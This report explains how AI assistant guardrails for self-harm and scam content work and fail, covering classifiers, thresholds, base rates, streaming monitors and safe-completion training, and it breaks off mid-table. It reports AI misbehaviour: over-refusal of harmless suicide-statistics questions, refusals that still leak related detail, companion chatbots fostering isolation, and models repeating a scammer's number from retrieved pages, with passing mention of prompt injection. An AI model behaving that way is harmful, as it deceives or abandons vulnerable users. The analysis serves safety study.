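# Why guardrails miss harmful advice from AI assistants: self-harm, scams in retrieved pages and the limits of output filtering

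## How an assistant's guardrails work and what counts as a failure

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers written requests using a large language model. Its guardrails are the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful output, some built into the model and others added around it. They enforce a content policy, the written rules on what the assistant may and may not produce. No single measure enforces those rules reliably, so developers combine several. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists three: refusals trained into the model, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection of misuse.

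Attackers break guardrails with prompts that override a model's training, but guardrails also fail in ordinary use. For example, a person might ask for help with a farewell letter to their family, or a traveller with a cancelled flight might ask for the airline's support number. The person writing the letter may be moving abroad, in hospice care, working on a novel, or thinking about suicide. The question about the airline is harmless, and any danger comes from the web page that supplies the answer.

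### The layers a message passes through

A moderation classifier may read a user's message before the assistant answers. The classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to fall into each category of the content policy, and it serves as an input filter when a developer applies it to the user's message. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, described its self-harm classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. OpenAI offers developers a free general-purpose classifier. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, it returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Three of the thirteen concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, a speaker's own intent, and instructions. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26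 Information for developers* (2026) documents the September 2024 version. Meta's counterpart, Llama Guard 3, has a separate category for suicide and self-harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that Meta lets developers decide whether to switch such protections on.

A false negative is harmful content that the filter lets through. For example, a person planning suicide asks for a farewell letter, and the message scores low because nothing in it sounds alarming. A false positive is harmless content that the filter flags, as when an employee wants to say goodbye to colleagues before starting a new job and a crisis banner appears. How bad either error is depends on what the developer has set the system to do when a score passes the threshold. The question about the airline is harmless and should score close to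 zero in every category.

Next, the assistant may use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents and adding their text to the model's input so that it can answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The letter doesn't require retrieval. For the support number, the assistant runs a web search and gives the model the text of a few results, which may include the airline's contact page, a travel forum, or a page that a fraudster has put up under the airline's name. Classifiers can check this text too, since OpenAI's moderation covers tool output that appears in the conversation, but a wrong telephone number on a page doesn't fall under any of the thirteen categories.

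Developers have worked hard on a related problem, prompt injection, in which a web page contains an instruction for the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance to such attacks in internal tests, up from 96.23%. But a model that ignores every planted instruction can still repeat a false support number, because it treats the number as a fact rather than an instruction.

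The model then writes its reply, guided by its training. It may give a refusal, such as "I can't help with this letter," or a safe completion, which offers as much help as the content policy allows and leaves out the harmful part. For a person who has shown signs of despair, a safe completion could mean leaving the letter unwritten, asking directly how they are, naming a helpline, and offering to help them write to a friend instead. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the same idea as a partial or high-level answer in place of unsafe detail.

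Training shapes the model's reply, but so does the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that most products give the model before the conversation starts. Its effect can be large. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, another Claude model played the user in extended conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of the conversations without a system prompt and in 94% with the claude.ai website's system prompt. Without a system prompt, it gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of single messages that might indicate risk, so its weakness is in long conversations.

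The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 points), but the two intervals do not overlap. Anthropic is also grading its own product against its own rubric. A company that builds an app on the bare model starts from the lower figure. Neither figure covers the full stack, because Anthropic ran these tests without the real-time monitoring it adds in production. OpenAI likewise tests Astra's safe completions without system-level safeguards, to make sure the model itself meets the standard. A published safety score therefore often describes one or two layers, and a reader who wants to know what reaches the user has to check which layers were tested.

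An output filter is the same kind of classifier applied to the assistant's reply, either after the model has written it or while it is still writing. In ChatGPT, OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in. Developers who build on OpenAI's models get scores and must decide what to do with them. OpenAI advises them against blocking replies automatically based on a score, and warns that a refusal can be flagged because it discusses harmful content. If a developer streams the reply to the screen as the model produces it, the scores arrive only once the full text exists, and by then the user may have read most of it. A tender farewell letter that never mentions dying would probably score low, and a sentence containing a telephone number would probably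 score even lower.

Product features act on the conversation as a whole, and some take effect before the model has answered. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from the model triggers Claude's crisis banner, which points to helplines and a safety-planning tool. The banner may therefore appear next to a reply that does not address the danger. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm is deliberately broad. It also covers people who ask how to help someone else and fiction that centres on the subject, and the company says it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. An unneeded banner does little harm because the user can dismiss it, but this policy would do much more harm if every flag blocked a reply.

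Routing changes which model answers. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through the context at length before it replies. The following month, OpenAI confirmed in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it was re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models.

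Human review is the last guardrail and is rarely used. OpenAI's reviewers examine conversations in which a user plans to hurt others, and may refer an imminent threat to the police. As of August 2025, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a different process, added since then, for self-harm cases. An adult user names a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, with a target of under an hour, and the contact may receive a short notice with no details of the chat. The traveller's question triggers none of these steps.

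### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is that the filter does not detect the harm. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its classifiers had let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was, and said it was adjusting its thresholds. That helps less with the farewell letter, where the message may contain nothing severe. The danger there shows in an indirect risk signal, which the user never states outright and which is clear only in context, such as a remark an hour earlier about being a burden to everyone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) concedes that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. The company is responding with more training and with "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that it keeps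 for a limited time and uses in later conversations. In OpenAI's own tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%, but the company gives no starting rate, so it is hard to tell how many such conversations still go wrong.

A system can also detect harm and fail to act on it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) identifies the study as DistressBench, from Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In about 35% of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correctly identified the distress but did not point to a resource such as a suicide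 hotline. That figure is a share of conversations, not of chatbots as the headline states. The failure was most pronounced in conversations of several turns, where the models tended to offer empathy instead of a referral. A more sensitive classifier would not help much here, because the models had already recognized the distress.

Product features can fail at the same point. Trusted Contact works only if the user has found the setting and named a person, and that person accepts the invitation within a week. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the set-up may be a challenge for someone in crisis. If a user has not enrolled, there is nobody to notify, even when the monitoring works perfectly.

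An assistant's response can itself cause harm. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce a chatbot's reply to a person asking about suicide, which consists of an apology, a statement that the request contains material related to self-harm, and a web address. Under the literal terms of most content policies, this reply is a success because it gives no dangerous information and names a resource. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation this way can amount to abandoning someone in crisis, and that how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. An assistant can also refuse someone who was never at risk. Declining a request that deserved an answer is called over-refusal. A 2025 RAND study by McBain and colleagues, summarised by Saltz and Leibowicz, found that Gemini would not directly say even how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. Such flat refusals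 have become rare, at least in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5.1 refused no harmless single questions about suicide and self-harm when run without a system prompt, and 0.45% of them on claude.ai.

The opposite mistake is to pass a harmful reply because it is worded as a refusal. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's replies to harmful requests of all kinds, it found that the model sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave closely related practical detail. Many of these replies actively discouraged the harmful act, and the company graded them strictly, but a check that looked only for the words of a refusal would have passed them.

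A reply can also be harmful without breaking any rule. For example, the assistant finds the fraudster's page and politely gives the traveller the number on it. None of OpenAI's thirteen categories fits that reply. The nearest is "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, and the reply gives no such advice. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit scams, but they govern what people do with the product, and here the user is the victim. The output filter has produced a false negative in the plain sense, since it let something harmful through. But a test of the classifier would count the result as correct, because testers label their examples by the policy's categories, and the reply falls under none of them.

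A farewell letter can fail in the same way, even when it is warm, well written and free of any objectionable line. But earlier messages may contain signs of the danger, and a model that considers enough of the conversation has some chance of finding them. The traveller's conversation contains no such signs. The true and false numbers are both strings of digits, so telling them apart requires a provenance check, such as seeing whether the number appears on the airline's own site.

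## Turning a content policy into labels and thresholds

Suppose a content policy forbids the assistant from writing a farewell letter for a user who may be suicidal. Before a filter can apply that written rule, the developer has to define a category of content, collect labelled examples of it, train a model to score new text, and choose the score at which the system acts.

### From a written rule to a score

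The category "may be suicidal" is hard to define because it could cover a hospice patient, a character in a novel, or somebody describing a crisis from twenty years ago. Whoever writes the policy has to decide which of these count. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or produce filters that catch far too much.

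People then use the definition to label examples as safe or unsafe. A traditional classifier, such as the one behind OpenAI's moderation service, learns from thousands of these labeled texts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy itself. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate safe texts from unsafe ones, using whatever differences the examples contain. If every unsafe example letter is sad and every safe one is cheerful, the model will learn to detect sadness. It will then flag the hospice patient and pass a calm, affectionate letter from someone in danger.

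Labels also include the errors of the people who assign them. In 2025, OpenAI asked clinicians whether its models' replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians rechecked 794 messages from a safety dataset that NVIDIA had released publicly and changed 55 of the labels, 29 of them from unsafe to safe. A classifier trained on the original labels learns those mistakes too, and a test built on the same labels scores the repeated mistakes as correct.

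The trained model's scores rank new texts by how suspicious they are, but a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean that 70% of texts with that score are harmful. The developer turns scores into decisions by setting one or more thresholds, such as a low one for showing a helpline and a much higher one for blocking a reply.

The weak point of this method is that it is hard to update when the policy changes. If the developer later decides to allow letters for novels, people have to relabel the examples and retrain the model.

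### Classifiers that read the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. The developer gives the model a written policy and the text to judge, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. The developer can change the rule on farewell letters by editing a paragraph of the policy. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or still changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when the developer has too few examples to train one.

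OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that such a policy contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and four to six short borderline examples. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and asks for an explicit order of precedence where rules conflict. It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. For the farewell letter, the criteria might list earlier remarks about being a burden as a warning sign. The examples might include one letter from a person leaving a job and another from a person who has said that nobody would miss them.

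OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of how reliably these models follow the policies in their prompts. Each prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the right label for every one. The larger model answered correctly for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, reached 52.2%.

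*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a policy hard to apply. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations written by a language model with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the classifier must return the exact set of broken rules. With about 16 independent rules, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b returned the correct set in 38.6% of cases. This fell to 2.0% when the policy contained exceptions and conditions, and to 0.2% when it also used invented concepts. GPT-5.5, a much larger general-purpose model that OpenAI has since superseded, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% on the same three levels.

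Exact matching is a harsh measure, because a typical conversation in the benchmark broke five to seven rules and many products need only detect whether any rule was broken. The drop still matters for self-harm, because a rule against farewell letters that makes exceptions for fiction, emigration and terminal illness has the structure that the model handled badly. Zhang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they had gpt-oss-safeguard-120b check one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already gathered, its exact matches on the policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This requires a separate run of the model for every rule.

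A model can give the right verdict without using the policy. *LPG* (2026) describes a test that takes a text that breaks one rule, deletes that rule from the policy, and checks whether the verdict changes to safe, as it should. A general model, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built specifically to enforce custom policies, did so in only 36%. It usually kept flagging text that the edited policy allowed, so a developer who relaxes a rule can't assume that the filter will apply the change.

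OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard is also too slow and expensive to run on everything, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. For self-harm, the company first uses a small, fast classifier with high recall to pick out messages on the subject, then has Safety Reasoner check them against a detailed set of categories. In some recent launches, such reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power.

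Newer systems try to reduce this overhead. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree, so the model finds the branch that applies and then judges the text against that branch alone. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are still a standard point of comparison. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), published a year after their release, tests them alongside other policy-reading guardrails and uses Qwen3Guard, a classifier with fixed categories, as the control.

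### What a yes-or-no flag loses

Either kind of classifier can return a simple yes or no, and many products use only that. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide instead grades messages from harmless to malicious, escalates only the top grade, and uses separate labels for text that contains spam and requests to write it. Grades matter more for suicide risk than for spam, because a person who feels hopeless needs a different response from a person with a plan for tonight. Since January 2026, California's law on companion chatbots has required operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

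Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, measured how much of this gradation a moderation classifier recovers. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist rated each on four levels adapted from a standard clinical scale:

- *Indicator* (127 posts): the post mentions suicide without any sign of personal risk, for example out of concern for a friend.
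- *Ideation* (54 posts): the writer feels hopeless or wishes not to exist, but has no plan.
- *Behavior* (123 posts): the writer is actively considering suicide and shows signs of preparation or urgency.
- *Attempt* (212 posts): the post describes an attempt, a goodbye or an immediate plan.

The results use a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

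F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. A filter with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. With four levels, the macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each level. Every level counts equally, so a classifier can't get a good macro F1 by doing well on the common levels and ignoring a rare one.

OpenAI's moderation classifier returns scores rather than risk levels, so Krishnan and colleagues had to divide the scores into four levels. In one version, they cut the higher of two self-harm scores at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. In the other, they used a weighted mix of all three self-harm scores, which did slightly better. When they merged the four levels into low risk and high risk, the weighted mix reached an F1 of 0.860 for high risk. On the original four levels, its macro F1 was only 0.395, compared with 0.238 for random guessing.

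Every post came from a crisis forum, so the score of 0.860 measures how well the classifier separates more severe posts from less severe ones. It doesn't show how well the classifier would find at-risk people among ordinary users. The score is also less impressive than it sounds, because 335 of the 516 posts were high risk. A program that labelled every post high risk would have a precision of 65%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.79.

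Most of the lost information concerned the middle levels. The classifier put 69 of the 123 *Behavior* posts and 21 of the 54 *Ideation* posts into the most severe band, about half of the people at those two levels. A service that called an emergency team for everyone in that band would soon exhaust its reviewers and frighten users.

Krishnan and colleagues then gave general language models a prompt written by the psychiatrist. The prompt defines each level and lists the distinctions a clinician would draw, such as whether the writer has a plan or is worried about somebody else. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reached a macro F1 of 0.562 and cost about a dollar per thousand posts. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.435 on these long, rambling posts, though it improved accuracy on short, clean sentences. Even 0.562 is still low, and no method got above about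 0.32 on *Ideation*, the level at which people express despair without a plan.

It is unclear how much of the better result came from the clinical wording. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the prompt and all 516 labels, which gave the prompt an advantage in matching the labels even though he wrote it before rating any posts. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts and never differed from each other by more than one level, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The comparison also changes both the instructions and the type of model, and hand-picked cut-offs may have hurt the moderation classifier's results. Two of the three authors have ties to the firm Wondi AI. Even with these limits, the study supports the simpler finding that a score built for flagging doesn't become a reliable scale of severity when someone cuts it into bands.

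### A crisis filter tested by its maker

A specialised classifier may do better at the original yes-or-no task. Verily, a health-technology company, built one for mental-health crises by giving a large language model detailed clinical instructions. Nelson and colleagues tested it in a study that Verily paid for, and eight of the nine authors work for the company and own shares in it.

They used language models to write 1,800 short messages. Half described a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, abuse, psychosis or an eating disorder, and half were routine health messages about things like appointments, insurance and test results. Two Verily clinicians labelled them all and agreed almost perfectly. The study reports sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of harmless messages that a filter correctly leaves alone. (The false positive rate is whatever remains: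 a specificity of 99% means that the filter flags 1% of harmless messages.)

The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages (a sensitivity of 0.990) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 routine ones (a specificity of 0.992). But the test was easy, because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright and the routine messages, such as questions about insurance bills, looked very different.

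The 794 messages from NVIDIA's dataset were harder to classify, since people had written them and the harmless ones had also come from a search for mental-health content. Sensitivity stayed high at 0.982, but specificity fell to 0.859, so the filter flagged 14% of the harmless messages, up from 0.8%.

Nelson and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on the same material. On Verily's messages it caught only 41.9% of the crises, with a single false alarm. Part of that gap exists because OpenAI's classifier has no category for neglect or psychosis. On suicide messages alone it caught 67.5%. Its threshold also contributes, since a classifier that raises one false alarm in 900 is probably set to flag very little, and a lower threshold would have caught more. On NVIDIA's messages the two filters were much closer, with OpenAI's at 0.882 sensitivity and 0.899 specificity. A buyer who saw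 only the first test would get a very different idea of both products.

### Message, reply or conversation

Verily's test messages all stood alone, and Nelson and colleagues warn that filters tend to fail more often over several turns. The developer has to decide how much text the classifier receives at a time, and the labels have to match that choice because earlier remarks can change what a request means. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), annotators therefore labelled each user message based on the conversation up to that point.

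A filter that checks single messages is fast and takes little compute, but it misses remarks whose meaning depends on earlier messages. A filter that checks replies needs at least the message before, because "yes, that sounds like a good idea" can't be judged without the question it answers. A filter that checks whole conversations has the most evidence but takes the most compute. If it rereads everything after each message, a conversation of 50 equally long messages requires it to process 1,275 messages' worth of text instead of 50.

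More text doesn't guarantee better judgement. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares classifiers using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Llama Guard 3 was almost perfect on machine-written conversations but fell to 0.695 on conversations written by people, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. A developer who tests only on machine-written conversations may therefore not notice that Llama Guard 3 does much worse on those written by people.

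Systems can keep some context with less computation. OpenAI does this with safety summaries, and clinicians advised it on when to write them and how long to consider them. Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, keeps a simple state. According to *Beyond Simulations* (2026), when Ash's classifier confirms a suicide risk, the system shows a crisis banner and monitors the model's replies more strictly for up to five further turns.

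Some harms appear only across a whole conversation. A companion chatbot that gradually persuades a lonely user to give up their friends may never write a sentence that breaks a rule. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, a second language model instructed to look for patterns such as emotional over-attachment, manipulation to keep the user talking, and encouragement of isolation. It reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and adds a warning if it finds such a pattern.

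In tests on 498 exchanges with five models, a psychotherapist judged 64 replies inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of them, a sensitivity of 59.4%, and wrongly flagged 22 of the other 433 that it processed, a specificity of 94.9%. Llama Guard 4, tested in the same role, caught none, presumably because it was trained on a different set of harms. These results are modest, and they leave the main claim untested. SHIELD's instructions concern patterns in a conversation, but every exchange consisted of one message and one reply, so the study doesn't show whether SHIELD can find a pattern that takes weeks to form.

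Rewording the policy that a classifier reads can have the same effect as moving a threshold, even when the classifier gives no score. SHIELD had the 59.4% sensitivity reported above when its instructions fully defined each harm. When the instructions only named the harms, sensitivity fell to 29.7% and specificity rose to 97.5%.

### Holding a reply back or checking it as it streams

An output filter works best on a complete reply, but an assistant that streams its text shows the user part of the reply before it is complete. The developer can delay the reply until it has been checked, check it piece by piece, or run the check in parallel and withdraw the text if it fails. OpenAI uses the parallel method for some of Safety Reasoner's work. This keeps the product fast, but a user may already have seen the text that the system removes.

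A filter that checks a reply piece by piece has to judge unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that scores each token as it appears and stops the reply after counting *k* harmful ones. The developer sets two thresholds, the score at which a token counts as harmful and the number *k*. With *k* = 1, a single misjudged token ends a harmless reply. A larger *k* makes this less likely but lets more harmful text through before the reply is stopped.

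How late such a monitor reacts is hard to measure. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests one on 813 unsafe replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins, but not the exact token. They probably couldn't have marked the token, since a sentence often becomes harmful only as a whole.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks replies by sentence, holding finished sentences in a short buffer while the classifier checks them. This adds little delay to safe replies, because the check runs while the model is writing the next sentence. Unsafe replies ended 64 to 451 tokens sooner, on average, than with a check at the end. This helps when a reply turns harmful at an identifiable point, but a farewell letter may not have such a point. For self-harm, where a few lines can be enough to hurt someone, it may be better to delay the whole reply briefly.

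### What a threshold does at the scale of a billion users

The figures so far come from tests in which harmful cases were common, making up half of Verily's messages and 13% of SHIELD's exchanges. In a real product they are rare, so a flag is less likely to be correct. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users (Dataconomy, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, 2025).

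The calculation below is an illustration and does not describe any actual filter. It assumes an assistant with 1 billion weekly users, of whom the same 0.15%, or 1.5 million people, are at risk. A filter with 95% recall finds 1,425,000 of them and misses 75,000. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 1% of the other 998.5 million users, or 9,985,000 people. Its precision is therefore

1,425,000 / (1,425,000 + 9,985,000) ≈ 12.5%

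Seven out of eight flags point to someone who is not at risk, although the filter is right about 99% of users. This happens because the base rate is low. There are 666 users who are not at risk for each one who is, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are users at risk.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row of this table repeats the calculation, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for a lower and a higher threshold.

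| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | At-risk people missed | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 15,000 | 49.9 million | 2.9% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 75,000 | 10.0 million | 12.5% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 300,000 | 1.0 million | 54.6% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the number of extra false flags for each additional person found rises. Lowering it from high to middle identifies another 225,000 people at risk, with about 40 extra false flags for each. Lowering it from middle to low identifies another 60,000, with about 666 for each. If a flag only brings up a helpline banner, those extra false flags may be acceptable for the sake of reaching one more person in danger. If a flag leads to a call to the police, even the high threshold would send officers to almost a million people who did not need them.

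Nelson and colleagues projected the precision of Verily's filter if 0.5% of messages concerned a crisis. They got 38% using the filter's error rates on Verily's own messages and 3.4% using its error rates on NVIDIA's. If only 0.15% of messages concerned a crisis, precision would fall to roughly 16% and 1%. The gap between the Verily and NVIDIA estimates comes almost entirely from specificity, which gets less attention than recall in most announcements of safety filters.

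The illustration also understates false flags because it counts one decision per user per week, while a filter that reads every message can be wrong about each one. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, a user who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the errors would cluster among people who often write about dark subjects, such as crime novelists, nurses and the bereaved.

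OpenAI calls the 0.15% an initial estimate and warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably, because the company also has to find these conversations with an imperfect detector. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add 0.1 percentage points of false cases, equal to two-thirds of the published figure.

Two classifiers in sequence can ease the trade-off, which is why OpenAI uses them for self-harm. Suppose the first is the low-threshold filter in the table. It passes on 51.4 million users, about 5% of the total, and a slower classifier that reads the policy examines only those. If the second keeps 96% of the people at risk and wrongly keeps 2% of the others, the pair finds about as many people at risk as the middle threshold does, with 1 million false flags instead of 10 million. Precision rises to 59%. These rates are also invented,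 and probably too favorable to the second classifier, because the harmless conversations it receives are the ones the first has already misclassified.

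## Choosing the response: refusal, safe completion or a person

Even with the second classifier, the assistant in the example above flags about 2.4 million people a week, and about a million of them are not at risk. The developer needs responses that help the people at risk without doing much harm to the rest. The assistant can refuse the request, answer part of it, show a crisis line, or pass the conversation to another model. The developer can also alert someone the user knows, or have an employee read the conversation.

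### What each response costs

A refusal is the simplest response to write into a policy, and if the model follows the policy, nothing dangerous reaches the user. But if a hospice patient and a person planning suicide both ask for help with a farewell letter, a refusal treats them alike and helps neither. A partial answer, which leaves out the harmful part, keeps the conversation going and helps people who had a good reason to ask. However, the model has to decide each time where the harmful part begins, and some texts, such as a farewell letter, have no separate harmful part to remove.

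A crisis line is very easy to show, but the user has to make the call, and someone who has seen the same banner ten times may have stopped reading it. Routing the conversation to a second model does little harm when the flag is wrong, because the user only gets a slower reply, perhaps in an unfamiliar tone. But routing helps only if the second model is better at these conversations.

Alerting a friend or relative brings in someone who can check on the user in person. A mistaken alert reveals something private and may frighten a family. Human review can prevent some of those mistakes, but it requires a stranger to read the conversation, and few reviewers are available. If each case took five minutes to review, 2.4 million cases a week would take 200,000 hours, or full-time work for about 5,000 people. OpenAI describes the team behind its Trusted Contact alerts as small, so software has to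 filter out nearly all cases before a person sees them.

Companies already combine these responses. In one exchange, for example, ChatGPT may refuse a request for self-harm instructions, show a local helpline and encourage the user to call a friend. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop, sorts current practice into six types of intervention. They range from hotline referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding, which directs a distressed person's attention to their immediate surroundings.

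The same analysis lists problems that the companies have not solved. Some users would rather keep talking to the AI than talk to a person. Most clinical guidance assumes a conversation between two people. Risk assessments are also poor at predicting who will attempt suicide, so a classifier could interpret every message correctly and still be a weak guide to what the user will do. That is a reason to use intrusive responses sparingly and to make the less intrusive ones good enough to offer widely.

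### Training a model to judge its own reply

Most flagged users will see only the model's reply, so its quality matters more than any other part of the response. OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a user's intent was harmful, then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company replaced this method for GPT-5.

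Two prompts about igniting a material common in fireworks illustrate the weakness of training a model to refuse based on the intent it infers from a prompt's wording. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model, which was trained this way, answered the neutral version in full and refused the other in one line. Safe-completion training instead teaches a model to judge whether its reply would be harmful.

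The training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples of good answers, OpenAI proceeds as follows:

1. It attaches the relevant section of its content policy to a prompt and instructs a reasoning model to consult it before answering.
2. It records the model's reasoning and its answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the examples with unsafe answers.
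4. The model in training receives the original prompt without the policy and learns to produce the recorded reasoning and answer. It therefore has to learn the policy well enough to apply it from memory.

OpenAI had used these steps before, in a method called deliberative alignment, but the examples in that method showed a choice between complying and refusing. The new examples show three kinds of reply. The model answers directly when the request is harmless. When policy restricts the subject without banning it, the model gives a safe completion, which is limited to general guidance. When it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

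The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards the kind that score well. Two further models do the scoring. One gives the reply a safety score *s* from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it fully complies with the policy and 0 means a severe or definite violation. The other gives a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward *r* is the product:

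r = h × s

A reply can get a high *h* in two ways. It can do what the user asked, which Yuan and colleagues call direct helpfulness, or it can serve the user's wider goals and well-being by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives, which they call indirect helpfulness. The scores below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
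| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Partial answer with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the two scores, a reply that scores zero for safety gets zero overall, however helpful it is. If OpenAI averaged them instead, the dangerous answer would score 0.50 and the bare refusal 0.55, so training would only slightly favor the refusal.

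The last row shows a weakness in the formula, because the partial answer violates the policy slightly and still scores higher overall than the refusal with alternatives. The formula penalizes minor violations without ruling them out, and the size of the penalty depends on how steeply the safety score falls near the policy's limit. For self-harm, a developer would want that score to fall very steeply.

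OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior to suit the new training. The test is now whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. The model may therefore describe in general terms how car thieves work but may not give a procedure. If a user openly states an intent to do harm, the model should disengage and decline politely, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. This rule is sensible for somebody who wants to blow up a building, but if it were applied to somebody who wants to die, it would end the conversation when that person most needs help.

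### How it compares with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the method of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is closer to what users experienced but less controlled, because GPT-5 was newer and more capable in many ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each, and had a reasoning model grade the replies.

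GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious prompts. In the controlled comparison, safety improved on the unclear prompts and stayed about the same on the others, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

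People then judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written what:

| Comparison | Training method | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
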